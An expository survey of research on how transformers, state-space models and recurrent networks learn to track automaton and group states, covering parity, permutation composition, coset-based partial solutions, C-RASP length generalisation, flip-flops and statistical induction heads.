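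In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, transformers, S4 and Mamba all failed to learn to compose these permutations with a fixed number of layers, while a simple recurrent network learned to do so with one. The theory predicts this, but the same models also did worse than recurrent networks on easier tracking problems, for which there is no such impossibility result. The TC⁰ limit is therefore unlikely to explain all of their difficulty.

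A small change to the model, letting each input select a full matrix, removes the limit. The matrix for a swap can then exchange two numbers in the state, so one layer can follow any sequence of swaps. Merrill and colleagues found that a model of this kind learned the task with a single layer. Its update is still linear, so a computer can multiply the matrices in pairs, just as it can compose the maps of an automaton. The model has a fixed number of layers, but the parallel calculation inside a layer takes about log T rounds, so the computation is not limited to constant depth.

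### Negative factors

For parity, a single number can replace the full matrix. The number starts at 1, and the model multiplies it by −1 whenever it reads a 1 and leaves it unchanged whenever it reads a 0. For the input 1 0 1 1, the number's values after each symbol are −1, −1, 1, −1, which stand for *odd*, *odd*, *even*, *odd*.

Many state-space models can't do this because they restrict the factors to values between 0 and 1. Suppose such a model reads a long string of ones, and each step multiplies the state by a and adds b. The correct answer alternates from step to step, but the state itself alternates only if a is negative. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, a state that starts at 0 becomes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, and the changes shrink until odd and even steps are indistinguishable. With a = 1, the state grows by the same amount each time, so it becomes a count, and the later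 layers would have to recognise even numbers of any size.

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) applies this idea to matrices. The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it multiplies certain combinations of the numbers in the state. Swapping two numbers x and y leaves their sum x + y unchanged but turns their difference x − y into y − x, so the eigenvalues of a swap are 1 and −1. A model whose matrices have no negative eigenvalues therefore can't carry out a swap in one step. Negative factors alone aren't enough in a diagonal model, because it still multiplies each number separately. The order of the factors therefore makes no difference, and the proof by Merrill and colleagues still applies.

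Gated DeltaNet, a newer linear recurrent design, uses non-diagonal matrices. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that, with both positive and negative eigenvalues, it can track the state of every finite automaton, including non-solvable ones, even at fixed precision. Adding transformer layers therefore can't extend the range of automata it tracks. With only positive eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet can't recognise strings that consist of an even number of *a*s, which is a parity problem. The proof of this limit assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't directly cover models that round their numbers.

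## Which of these solutions does training find, and where do they break?

A shallow transformer can simulate an automaton if it has the right weights, but gradient descent has to find them. To test whether it can, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, including counters, rows of cells, nested brackets and permutations of up to five objects. Each network had to output the state after every symbol of a 100-symbol sequence. Every batch contained new random sequences, so each network was trained on at most a few million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences and couldn't succeed by memorising them.

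For every semiautomaton tested, the best network gave the right state at more than 99 per cent of positions in new sequences. One of these semiautomata tracks the permutations of five objects, which a network with a fixed number of layers probably can't do at every length. At a length of 100, composing maps in pairs takes only seven rounds, but the trained networks needed 13 layers to pass 99 per cent.

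The depth that worked didn't always match the theory. Learning the even permutations of four objects took ten layers, but learning those of five objects took only seven, although the smaller group is solvable and is contained in the larger one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger group may be easier because its labels carry more information, with 60 possible states instead of 12.

### What the best of 20 runs conceals

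Each of these scores is the highest of 20 runs, because Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether training can find a shortcut at all. The medians are often much lower:

| Task | Layers | Best of 20 runs | Median of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of four cells | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Parity counter | 4 | 100% | 80.9% |
| Counter modulo 4 | 15 | 100% | 64.3% |
| Two parity counters at once | 16 | 100% | 59.3% |
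| Permutations of five objects | 16 | 99.9% | 99.1% |

In theory, one layer is enough for a parity counter, but the typical four-layer network was right at only 81 per cent of positions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Results varied widely between runs, and some networks lost accuracy they had gained. Averaging the weights over recent training steps generally helped. A network with 99 per cent accuracy still gets an average of one state wrong in every 100-symbol sequence.

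Accuracy also doesn't reveal which shortcut a network has learned. Liu and colleagues examined the attention patterns of four-layer networks trained on the row of cells. In the first layer, some attention was spread evenly over the sequence, as a running total of the moves requires. In the last layer, some attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) concentrated on the times when the marker was at a wall. These patterns fit the two-layer construction, but Liu and colleagues don't claim that the networks match it in detail, and they could interpret only a few simple models.

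### Networks that count ones

A transformer that tracks parity by counting the ones may fail on totals that were rare in training. Liu and colleagues tested this with strings of 40 fair coin flips, which contain about 20 ones, and then changed the proportion of ones while keeping the length the same. Accuracy fell sharply as the proportion moved away from one half, and it was lower for unusual totals. An LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its hidden state keeps, made no mistakes on these strings.

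Strings with few ones caused more errors than strings with many, possibly because the transformer had learned to associate totals with positions. In training, a total of five usually occurs around the tenth symbol, but a string with few ones may not reach it until the end. Training with randomly shifted position numbers greatly improved accuracy on low totals, which supports this explanation. The evidence for counting is still behavioural, since Liu and colleagues didn't locate the total inside the network.

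The LSTM also did better with incomplete labels. When training revealed each state only with some probability, transformers still did well on parity, but on permutations of five objects their accuracy dropped as the labels became sparser, while the LSTM's accuracy didn't change.

A scratchpad can make a transformer work step by step too. Liu and colleagues trained one on sequences that alternated between inputs and correct states, so it could find each new state from the previous state and the current symbol. At test time it wrote its own states into the sequence. The scratchpad alone didn't help with longer sequences, because a network can still use the same shortcut instead of the written states. Liu and colleagues added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby positions. With both changes, the transformer handled unusual proportions of ones and sequences of up to 128 symbols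 after training on 40. However, it now needs one step per symbol, like the LSTM.

Written steps also work for harder groups. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers that wrote out every intermediate product made no mistakes on sequences of up to 128 even permutations of five objects. When the researchers erased these steps at test time, accuracy fell to chance. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to track permutations this way by gradient descent.

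### Two ways of composing permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied the algorithms that transformers use to track permutations without writing out steps. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some already trained to predict ordinary text, on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. The models that learned the task fell into two groups.

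The first group's behaviour matches the associative algorithm, which composes permutations in pairs, as in the logarithmic-depth construction. The second group's behaviour matches a parity-associative algorithm. The result of a sequence is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations, so a network can find the result's parity in a few early layers by counting the odd permutations. For three objects, knowing the parity narrows the six possible arrangements to three, and composing in pairs determines which of the three is correct.

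Li and colleagues distinguished the two with activation patching, which replaces some of the numbers inside a network with those from a run on another input. Suppose a network composes eight permutations in pairs. The information about the first permutation that is needed for the final answer is at position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. If a researcher changes the first permutation and then restores the original numbers across a stretch of positions at one layer, the original answer should return only if the stretch reaches the position that holds this information, so the necessary stretch doubles with each layer.

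Some models showed this doubling for every kind of change. Others showed it only when the change kept the parity of the final arrangement the same. When the parity changed, restoring earlier positions in the middle layers could bring back part of the original answer but left its parity wrong, so the parity must already have reached the last position by those layers.

Linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations, gave matching results. In both groups of models, probes on deeper layers could predict the final state of longer sequences. Probes could also predict the parity from early layers of parity-associative models, but in associative models they could do so only from the final layer or not at all. The parity-associative models had attention heads that focused on odd permutations. For three objects, the clearest such head favoured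 odd permutations at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3 per cent for the highest-scoring head in an associative model.

As Li and colleagues point out, the two algorithms must produce these patterns, but another mechanism might produce them too, so the patterns don't prove that the models use either algorithm. The results are evidence against step-by-step simulation across the layers. They also show no sign of a fully parallel solution for three objects, although the earlier construction with the arrow and dial is one. The parity-associative models counted to find the parity, which corresponds to the arrow, but apparently not to find the position of the dial.

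### What decides which algorithm emerges

About half of the GPT-2 models learned the associative algorithm and half the parity-associative one, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned, but changing only the order of the training examples sometimes changed the outcome.

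Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by changing what it was trained on first. Models that first learned to predict only parity then learned the parity-associative algorithm, including Pythia models already trained on language. Models that started from random weights and first learned to predict symbols in artificial documents, each with its own mixture of topics, always learned the associative algorithm. Documents of random symbols didn't have this effect. Of five GPT-2 models first trained on short permutation sequences, two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one.

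The two kinds of model differed from early in training. Associative models improved on parity and on the full state together, while parity-associative models first learned the parity over the whole sequence and only later the state. Both kinds were nearly perfect up to a certain sequence length, after which accuracy fell steeply. In parity-associative models, accuracy fell at shorter lengths for the state than for parity. Associative models generally remained accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did.

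### Cosets and quotients

A network that has learned only the parity can rule out some states but can't choose among the others. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, show that many transformers stop at partial solutions like this, and that parity is only one example.

Their tasks use groups, which are sets of reversible operations where combining or undoing operations always gives another member of the set. For example, the six permutations of three balls in three cups form a group. Instead of the full arrangement, an observer could remember only whether it is even or odd, which gives two classes of three arrangements, or only which cup holds ball 1, which gives three classes of two.

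The classes in both sets are cosets of a smaller group H inside the full group. The coset of a permutation q contains every result of performing a member of H and then q. For parity, H contains the three even permutations. For the location of ball 1, H contains the swap of the other two balls and the permutation that moves nothing. An observer who knows the current coset can always work out the next one from the next permutation.

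With parity, the classes of two consecutive stretches also determine the class of the whole. For example, an even stretch followed by an odd one is odd. This isn't true of the location of ball 1. If the first stretch moves ball 1 from cup 1 to cup 2, the observer needs to know what the second stretch does to a ball in cup 2, but the second stretch's class only records what it does to a ball in cup 1. When classes can be combined as parities can, they form a group called a quotient. A network that composes stretches in pairs can therefore use a quotient as its summary, while a network that reads one symbol at a time can use any coset.

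The 12 even permutations of four objects form the group A₄. There are three ways to split four objects into two pairs, and each permutation in A₄ either keeps all three pairings in place or cycles them. Grouping the permutations by their effect on the pairings gives a quotient with three classes of four permutations each.

Zhang and Li trained a four-layer transformer with about three million parameters on random sequences from A₄. It tracked the exact state for only a few symbols. Between positions 17 and 100, its answer was in the right class of four states 99.96 per cent of the time but was the right state only 24.98 per cent of the time. On average, it gave the four states in the right class nearly equal probability. Linear probes on models of this kind identified the class almost perfectly but distinguished its members no better than chance.

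### One over the class size

If a model knows the class and nothing more, it should find the exact state with a probability of one over the class size. This prediction has no adjustable parameters, and it fits groups with very different structures. The measured values are shares of the answers that fell in the right class:

| Group | States | Class size | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
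| D₄, symmetries of a square | 8 | 2 | 50% | 49.95–50.05% |
| S₃, permutations of three objects | 6 | 3 | 33.33% | 33.32–33.39% |
| A₄, even permutations of four objects | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% |
| SL(2,3), a group of matrices | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% |
| S₄, permutations of four objects | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| S₅, permutations of five objects | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

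The classes are the elements of the abelianization, the most detailed quotient of the group in which the order of multiplication makes no difference. A₄ and SL(2,3) both have three classes, so the difference in accuracy between them comes from the size of the classes rather than their number. For S₃, S₄ and S₅, the class size is also the number of different commutators.

This quotient is exactly what a model can recover without using the order of its inputs. A model is order-blind if its output depends only on how often each symbol has occurred. Reordering a sequence changes its product only by commutators, so the product can change but stays in the same class. Zhang and Li prove that, for sequences of at least three symbols, an order-blind model can determine a property of the product on every input only if that property is the same for all members of each class.

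A second theorem covers average accuracy. Some sequences still give an order-blind model extra information. If every symbol leaves the state unchanged, for example, the counts alone determine the product. But such cases become rare in long random sequences. For a finite group with uniformly random inputs and classes of size f, the best possible accuracy after t symbols exceeds 1/f by at most

(1 − 1/f) · √((t + 3) / 2ᵗ⁺¹)

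For A₄ at t = 17, this is less than 0.7 percentage points.

Trained transformers come close to ignoring order in this way. In 28 runs on seven groups, Zhang and Li shuffled the symbols before each position. Beyond the opening stretch that a model tracked exactly, its predictions barely changed: the average difference was between 0.001 and 0.016 bits on a scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't prove that the models use only counts. In a different set-up with restricted inputs, 5 of 21 runs showed signs of learning a finer quotient that depends on order.

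### Five million updates

More training may not get a model past a partial solution. Zhang and Li continued one S₄ run for five million updates, or 1.28 billion training sequences, and at the end the model tracked the exact state for only the first nine symbols. From position 17 onwards, it had the right parity 99.67 per cent of the time, but within that parity it had the right state only 8.28 per cent of the time, about the 1 in 12 expected from guessing. S₄ has a finer quotient with six classes of four states, but the model's accuracy on those classes never exceeded 34.1 per cent, roughly what guessing from the parity alone would give.

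Long training runs on other groups extended the exact opening stretch further, though not steadily. In one run on D₄, it grew to 37 symbols and later shrank to 21. Mamba-2, a state-space model, also stopped at partial solutions in many runs.

### Recurrent networks take other routes

LSTMs and GRUs, a simpler kind of gated recurrent network, solved D₄, A₄ and S₄ in all 36 runs with about as many parameters as the transformers. They too passed through partial solutions, but these weren't always quotients. One LSTM on S₅ learned the position of one of the five objects, then two, then three, and finally the whole arrangement, without ever going through a stage of knowing only the parity. Its accuracy levelled off near 1/24, 1/6 and 1/2 along the way, because 24, 6 and 2 arrangements were still possible at those stages.

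The contrast is clearest for A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects, because every quotient of this group keeps either the full state or no information about it. The small transformers stayed at chance, about 1.7 per cent accuracy. Six recurrent networks first learned the locations of two objects, which leaves three possible arrangements, and then reached about 99 per cent or more, although one later lost that accuracy. Their success depended on the learning rate, and with a higher one three GRUs were still below 4 per cent after 40,000 updates.

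To check that the networks used these cosets internally, Zhang and Li ran two sequences in different cosets and copied part of the hidden state from the first run into the second. In four of the six networks, replacing the state's components along three directions was enough to make the second run follow the first run's coset through the next 50 symbols, with 90 to 99.9 per cent agreement. In those three dimensions, the average states for the 20 cosets lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron. The rotations of a dodecahedron have the same structure as A₅, so each input could update the average states by a rotation.

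No ordinary transformer in the surveys went through a stage that tracked cosets without forming a quotient. One S₄ transformer did when its final-layer output at each position was fed into the next position, but two others with different starting weights didn't.

### Why some transformers stop halfway

The accounts agree that transformers readily learn features that don't depend on order, such as the count of ones, the parity of a permutation and the classes of the abelianization. In the parity-associative models of Li and colleagues, from around the second layer, probes for three objects gave the right state a probability of about one third, or one over the size of a parity class. Those models went on to learn the rest, but most of the small transformers in the newer experiments didn't.

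The choice of inputs explains part of the difference. Liu and colleagues used only a few of the possible permutations as inputs, whereas Zhang and Li usually used the whole group. Zhang and Li also trained three-layer transformers on D₄ with settings modelled on the older experiments. Tracking was nearly perfect when the only inputs were a quarter turn and a reflection. With all eight symmetries as inputs, the same kind of network found the right member of the class only half the time.

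Restricting the inputs to quarter turns and reflections creates an extra shortcut. At any given position in the sequence, the state of D₄ then depends only on whether three counts are even or odd: the number of quarter turns, the number of reflections, and the number of reflections at even positions. A network that gets D₄ right on these inputs may therefore be counting moves instead of composing them.

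But restricting the inputs is neither sufficient nor necessary for exact tracking. With Zhang and Li's usual training settings, transformers stopped at the partial solution on D₄ even with the two-symbol input. Li and colleagues used all six permutations of three objects and still obtained models that tracked the full state. Their models were much larger, and size or depth may have helped. When Zhang and Li trained networks of this type from random weights for 10,000 steps, the typical length tracked exactly grew from 6.5 symbols with 3 layers to 39 with 12. But on S₅, none of their 108 smaller networks, which had 4, 8 or 12 layers, showed the associative pattern within the training budget.

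According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), it is an open question when gradient training favours algebraic shortcuts over composing step by step or in pairs. Zhang and Li suggest that the input distribution affects both what a model represents and the gradients that could refine it. One possible obstacle is that these gradients cancel. If a model treats the four members of a class in A₄ alike, examples with different correct members push its weights in different directions, and the average push can be close to zero. At position 40, the combined signal in nine transformers was 0.8 to 3.3 per cent of what it would have been if all the individual signals had pointed the same way.

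This is consistent with the plateau but doesn't establish its cause. Zhang and Li altered the gradients during training, in one case along a direction taken from later progress. That change improved accuracy at some positions but didn't lengthen the stretch that the model tracked exactly.

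## Which automata can a transformer learn well enough to handle longer inputs?

A transformer that tracks an automaton well at the lengths used in training may fail on longer sequences. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) tests this on several groups. On the smaller groups, transformers got at most three strings in a thousand completely right beyond the training length, while an LSTM made no mistakes. On permutations of five objects, even the LSTM's accuracy fell, from 99.9 per cent of strings at length 40 to 85.8 per cent at length 1,000. A transformer that repeated the same layers for every symbol got 68.2 per cent right at length 40 and none at length 1,000, although it had enough depth to process the symbols one at a time.

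Proofs that transformers can represent automata don't guarantee that a trained transformer will handle longer inputs, because the weights they construct may differ for each length. Strings of up to 50 symbols never contain 51 ones, so a network that counts ones gets no training on that total, and many networks that agree on all strings up to length 50 disagree on longer ones. Length generalisation requires a single procedure that works at every length, and training has to produce that procedure rather than an alternative that fits the data equally well.

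### Programs that count

Yang and Chiang introduced C-RASP, a small programming language for such procedures, in 2024. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), it has become the standard formalism for studying what transformers can do. A program is a fixed list of lines, and each line gives every position in the string either a truth value or a whole number. A line can check the symbol at a position, combine earlier truth values, count the positions so far at which an earlier line is true, or add, subtract and compare counts. The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position.

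Suppose a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. This program checks that the brackets match and never nest more than two deep:

1. height = (number of a's so far) − (number of b's so far)
2. outside = height is below 0 or above 2
3. errors = number of positions so far where *outside* is true
4. accept = errors is 0 and height is 0

For a a b b a b, the heights are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the program accepts the string. For a b b a, they are 1, 0, −1, 0. The final height is again 0, but the third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened, so the program rejects the string.

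The same four lines work for a string of any length, and attention suits them well. If a head attends evenly and assigns +1 to a and −1 to b, its output has the same sign as the height, however long the string is.

No C-RASP program of this kind can compute parity. In a string of only a's, the count of each symbol either grows by one at each position or stays at zero. A comparison between sums of such counts can change a few times early on, but eventually one side stays ahead and the answer stops changing. Counts based on that answer then also grow steadily or stop growing, so later comparisons settle too. After some point, every line of the program gives a constant answer, while the parity keeps alternating.

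### From programs to a prediction

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) connect these programs to learning. They imagine an ideal learner that sees the correct output for every string up to length n/2. Among the transformers that fit all these strings, it chooses one with nearly the lowest complexity penalty. The penalty covers the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and any attention that depends on the distance between positions, but not the width. They prove that if a C-RASP program can compute the task, the chosen transformer is also correct up to length n for all large enough n.

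The proof works by elimination. Transformers whose penalty is below a given value carry out only finitely many different algorithms, whatever their size. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training strings are that long, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

The theorem also covers an extended C-RASP, in which programs can use nearby positions and whether a position is odd or even. These programs can recognise an even number of a's when the string contains nothing else, because they only need to check whether its length is even. Huang and colleagues prove that they still cannot recognise parity if other symbols can appear between the a's.

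They tested the prediction on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of them and proved that none exists for the other four. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 languages and failed on the other four. Circuit classes such as TC⁰ predicted the results much less well. The failures are only experimental evidence, because the theorem doesn't imply that transformers must fail on tasks outside C-RASP when the test strings are just twice as long. Gradient descent also differs from the ideal learner because it uses only a sample of the strings and may not find the simplest transformer that fits them.

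### Two languages that look alike

Finding a program for a language, or proving that none exists, used to require a separate argument for each language. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides whether a program exists for any given regular language, in time polynomial in the size of the language's automaton.

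Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to strings of up to 150 symbols for the language (ab+bbaa)\* but not for (ab+aabb)\*. The plus sign means "or" and the star means any number of repetitions, so strings in the first language consist of the blocks ab and bbaa, and strings in the second consist of ab and aabb.

To decide such cases, the procedure looks for running totals that return to the same value whenever the automaton returns to the same state. Other totals are useless in long strings, because repeating a loop that changes a total eventually pushes it past every number in the program, and the results of comparisons with it stop changing. The procedure uses the totals it finds to tell states apart, uses those distinctions to build finer totals, and repeats until it has separated all the states or can make no more progress.

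For both languages, the height (a's minus b's) is a suitable total, because every block has as many a's as b's. In the first language, the height is −1 after both b and bba, but the next symbol must be b after the first and a after the second. A second total distinguishes these cases. It goes up by 1 when a b brings the height to −1 and down by 1 when an a brings the height to −1. It is therefore 1 after b, 0 after bba, and 0 at the end of every block.

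In the second language, the height is 1 both after a and after aab. The blocks ab and aabb both begin with a step from height 0 to 1 and end with a step from 1 to 0. If a total returns to its starting value after each block, the two middle symbols of aabb must therefore add zero to it. The total is then the same after aab as after a, so no suitable total can tell these two prefixes apart, and the language is outside C-RASP.

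These totals replace the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition, whose resettable memories and indivisible permutation groups can't be written in C-RASP. Yang and colleagues prove that the regular languages in C-RASP are exactly those recognised by a cascade of bracket matchers, each with a limit on nesting depth.

They then trained small GPT-2 models on each of 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested how well the models tracked the automaton's state throughout strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training length on languages in C-RASP, but fell rapidly on the others, usually soon after length 50. This pattern did not change with ten times as much data on the 100 languages where they tried it, and it also held for 50 more complicated languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

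For each language, Yang and colleagues chose the model settings that did best on the longest test strings, and tried up to 1,000 random initialisations to find five that were perfect at the training lengths. The successes therefore show that training can find a solution that works on longer inputs, but not that a typical run will find one. This selection also makes the failures more convincing, because the models failed even with the best settings.

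Li and Cotterell had concluded in 2025 that transformers fail on every language whose automaton can return to a state after leaving it. Yang and colleagues point out that this study included only three such languages from C-RASP and trained models to classify whole strings instead of predicting at every position.

Yang and colleagues' models had no position encodings. Their inputs had a separator after each symbol, which kept the model from reading the latest symbol directly. Without the separator, a model could recognise strings that end in b by looking at the last symbol. This shortcut fails if irrelevant symbols can follow the b, because the task then requires memory.

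### One bit of memory

A flip-flop is a resettable memory that holds one bit. Before this theory existed, Liu, Ash and colleagues found in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) that transformers couldn't learn to simulate a flip-flop reliably. Their sequences had 512 symbols, alternating between an instruction (write, read or ignore) and a bit. After each read, the network had to output the bit that followed the latest write. For example, the correct output after "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read" is 1.

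In training, 80 per cent of the instructions were "ignore" and 10 per cent were "write". The tests included sparse sequences, where 1 per cent of the instructions were writes, and dense ones, where nearly half were. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as much data as the transformers made no mistakes in any of 100 runs. Transformers could appear perfect on new sequences with the same mix of instructions as in training, but they made scattered errors on both sparse and dense ones. Their error rate varied widely between runs, and even between training steps of the same run.

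One cause is that attention becomes diluted as the input gets longer. If a head gives the correct position 1,000 times as much weight as any other, that position receives 95 per cent of the attention among 50 positions, but only 67 per cent among 500 and 17 per cent among 5,000. Dilution can't explain the errors on dense sequences, where the latest write is usually close by. There the head has to attend most to the latest of many writes, and Liu and colleagues show in a simplified model that it can attend almost entirely to the wrong one unless the model's weights satisfy an exact condition.

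Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense sequences worked best, and 6 of 25 runs with this mixture made no detectable errors. More data of the original kind, longer training and larger networks also helped, but by orders of magnitude less. Penalizing the network for spreading out its attention reduced errors about tenfold. Across the 10,625 transformers that Liu and colleagues trained, only the broader training data eliminated the errors.

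The later theory gives a reason to expect transformers to have trouble with flip-flops on longer inputs. It uses totals that add a fixed value for each instruction and must be the same whenever the memory is in the same state. Writing 1 when the memory already holds 1 leaves the state unchanged, so "write 1" must add zero, even when it changes the memory from 0 to 1. The same applies to "write 0", so no such total can record the bit. Huang and colleagues prove that even the extended C-RASP can't express a flip-flop with an "ignore" instruction, and an equivalent language was among the four that transformers failed on in their experiments.

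Every sequence in the flip-flop tests had 512 symbols, so they didn't test longer inputs. A two-layer transformer can represent the task at a fixed length, which is consistent with the success of the broader training data. The theory implies that a transformer trained this way should still fail on long enough sequences.

The row of four cells has the same problem. The moves L L L R put the marker in cell 2 from anywhere, R R R L put it in cell 3, and L R R L leave it where it was if it started in either of those two cells. These three sequences act as "write 0", "write 1" and "ignore", so a procedure that tracked the marker at every input length could also simulate a flip-flop. Two-layer transformers learned to track the marker perfectly at length 100, but the theory predicts that they won't generalise to arbitrarily long sequences.

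### How long must the training strings be?

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success once the training strings are long enough, but it doesn't specify that length. A sufficient length exists for each program size, because there are finitely many programs of that size. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the program's size, even for programs that only have counts within counts, like the bracket program.

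If such an algorithm existed, we could decide whether a program accepts at least one string by running the program on every string up to the calculated length. The proof constructs programs that accept a string only if the counts of its symbols solve a given equation in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide whether such equations have solutions, so none can calculate the length either.

This result describes the hardest programs of each size, and some useful ones are far easier to learn. For example, transformers learned to match brackets nested two deep from strings of at most 50 symbols. For transformers with fixed precision, the same paper proves that an exponential length is always sufficient and sometimes necessary. But these weaker transformers can recognise only languages whose automata never return to a state after leaving it, which excludes even (ab)\*.

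The size of the program also matters in practice. For example, a C-RASP program can recognise strings with an even number of ones and at most 2k ones by checking whether the number of ones is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 2k. The theory therefore predicts length generalisation for every k, but in experiments transformers fail for moderately large k.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the number of training examples. For two restricted versions of C-RASP, they prove that a number exponential in the program's size is enough. The program for bounded parity has about k comparisons, so the bound is exponential in k. A program that checks for more than k ones needs one comparison, and writing down k takes about log k digits, so the bound is polynomial in k. On the second task, their transformer was at least 93.8 per cent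 accurate on strings up to three times the training length, for every k they tried from 2 to 64. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that bounded parity needs exponentially many examples.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider string length and the number of examples together, for fixed-precision transformers and random strings. Strings of length two are too short to show the full behaviour of a task that requires an a, later a b and later another a. In general, their theorem guarantees nothing below a threshold length C. At exactly C, very few random strings contain the right sequence of events. With a two-symbol alphabet and C = 15, the bound at length 15 requires 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as many examples as for very long strings. At length 30 the factor is about 1.7. Beyond that length, adding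 examples helps more than lengthening the strings.

None of these bounds account for how gradient descent finds a solution. The length bounds of Yang and colleagues assume that the learner sees every string up to the given length and fits all of them perfectly. Henry and colleagues allow a random sample, but their learner either picks any transformer that fits the sample or draws random weights until they fit it.

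### Writing out the states

A transformer that writes out each state still has to look up the previous state and the next operation in a text that grows with the problem. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves how far this lookup works for a trained one-layer transformer without position encodings. In its task, every state has a variable name, and statements such as "b is the result of applying this operation to a" link the names, so the network can find the right statement by its name instead of its position.

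Whether a transformer can handle longer inputs depends on how the automaton's operations act on its states. The action is called simply transitive if exactly one operation leads from any state to any other, as with the rotations of a six-position dial. For such actions, a transformer trained on short problems of a fixed length provably solves problems of length dᶜ, where d is the greatest length the set-up allows and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c were one half and d were 10,000, it would solve problems of length 100.

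Following one ball among five cups is different because 24 of the 120 permutations move a ball from cup 1 to cup 2. For actions like this, the theorem guarantees generalisation only to a constant multiple of the training length.

The difference comes from how strongly attention concentrates on the two relevant statements. With simply transitive actions, training makes it very concentrated, so a longer text with many more irrelevant statements does little harm. With permutations of the cups, the irrelevant statements keep some of the attention, and their combined share grows with the length of the problem until the lookup fails. The same dilution affects the flip-flop.

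A transformer can learn to solve longer problems by training on its own solutions. Once it has learned problems of a given length from its own written steps, it can solve problems twice as long, and those solutions become the next training set. Ten rounds multiply the length by about a thousand. In experiments, transformers trained on short problems were nearly perfect on much longer ones for rotations of a six-position dial, but not for permutations of five objects. After several rounds of self-training, they did as well on the permutations as on the dial.

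## How does a transformer predict a Markov chain it has never seen?

A network that tracks an automaton can store the transition rule in its weights, but a network doing the in-context Markov task has to estimate new transition probabilities from each sequence. If the chain has two symbols, A and B, the probability that B follows A and the probability that B follows B define it. The researcher draws both probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 for each training sequence.

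### Where the add-one rule comes from

Suppose the sequence so far is A B A B A A B A. The current symbol, A, has occurred four times before, followed by B, B, A and B. If B follows A with probability q, these four transitions have a probability of q³(1 − q). Every value of q was equally likely at the start, so each value now has a probability proportional to q³(1 − q). The best prediction for B is the average of q under these new probabilities:

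∫ q · q³(1 − q) dq / ∫ q³(1 − q) dq = (1/30) / (1/20) = 4/6

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. In general, if the current symbol has occurred N times before and B followed it c times, the estimate is (c + 1)/(N + 2). For an alphabet of k symbols it is (c + 1)/(N + k). This is the bigram strategy with one added to each count.

The rule ignores how the first symbol was chosen. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman and colleagues draw it from the chain's long-run distribution, so it carries a little information about the chain. This information matters less as the sequence grows.

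The unigram strategy ignores order. Five of the eight symbols are A, so after adding one to each count, it gives A a probability of 6/10, or 60 per cent. The bigram strategy instead favours B, at 67 per cent. The add-one rule is only an approximation for unigrams, because a random chain's long-run frequencies are more often near one half than near 0 or 1.

Some chains make the unigram strategy useless. If each of two symbols, A and B, is followed by itself with probability 0.1, both occur half the time in the long run, so counting symbols does no better than guessing. Someone who knew the transition probabilities could predict the next symbol correctly 90 per cent of the time.

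### A circuit that averages what came next

A transformer can carry out the bigram strategy with two layers of attention. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and copies its symbol. In the second, the last position attends equally to every position whose copied symbol matches the current one. For the example, this gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
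| Symbol | A | B | A | B | A | A | B | A |
| Copied by layer 1 | – | A | B | A | B | A | A | B |
| Attention from position 8 in layer 2 | 0 | ¼ | 0 | ¼ | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |

The four positions that receive attention hold B, B, A and B, so their average gives B a probability of 3/4. This differs from 4/6 because it leaves out the added counts, but the difference shrinks as the sequence grows.

Researchers had already found similar circuits, called induction heads, in language models. An ordinary induction head finds the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies the symbol that came next, which here is the B at position 7. The statistical induction head instead averages over the symbols that followed all earlier occurrences.

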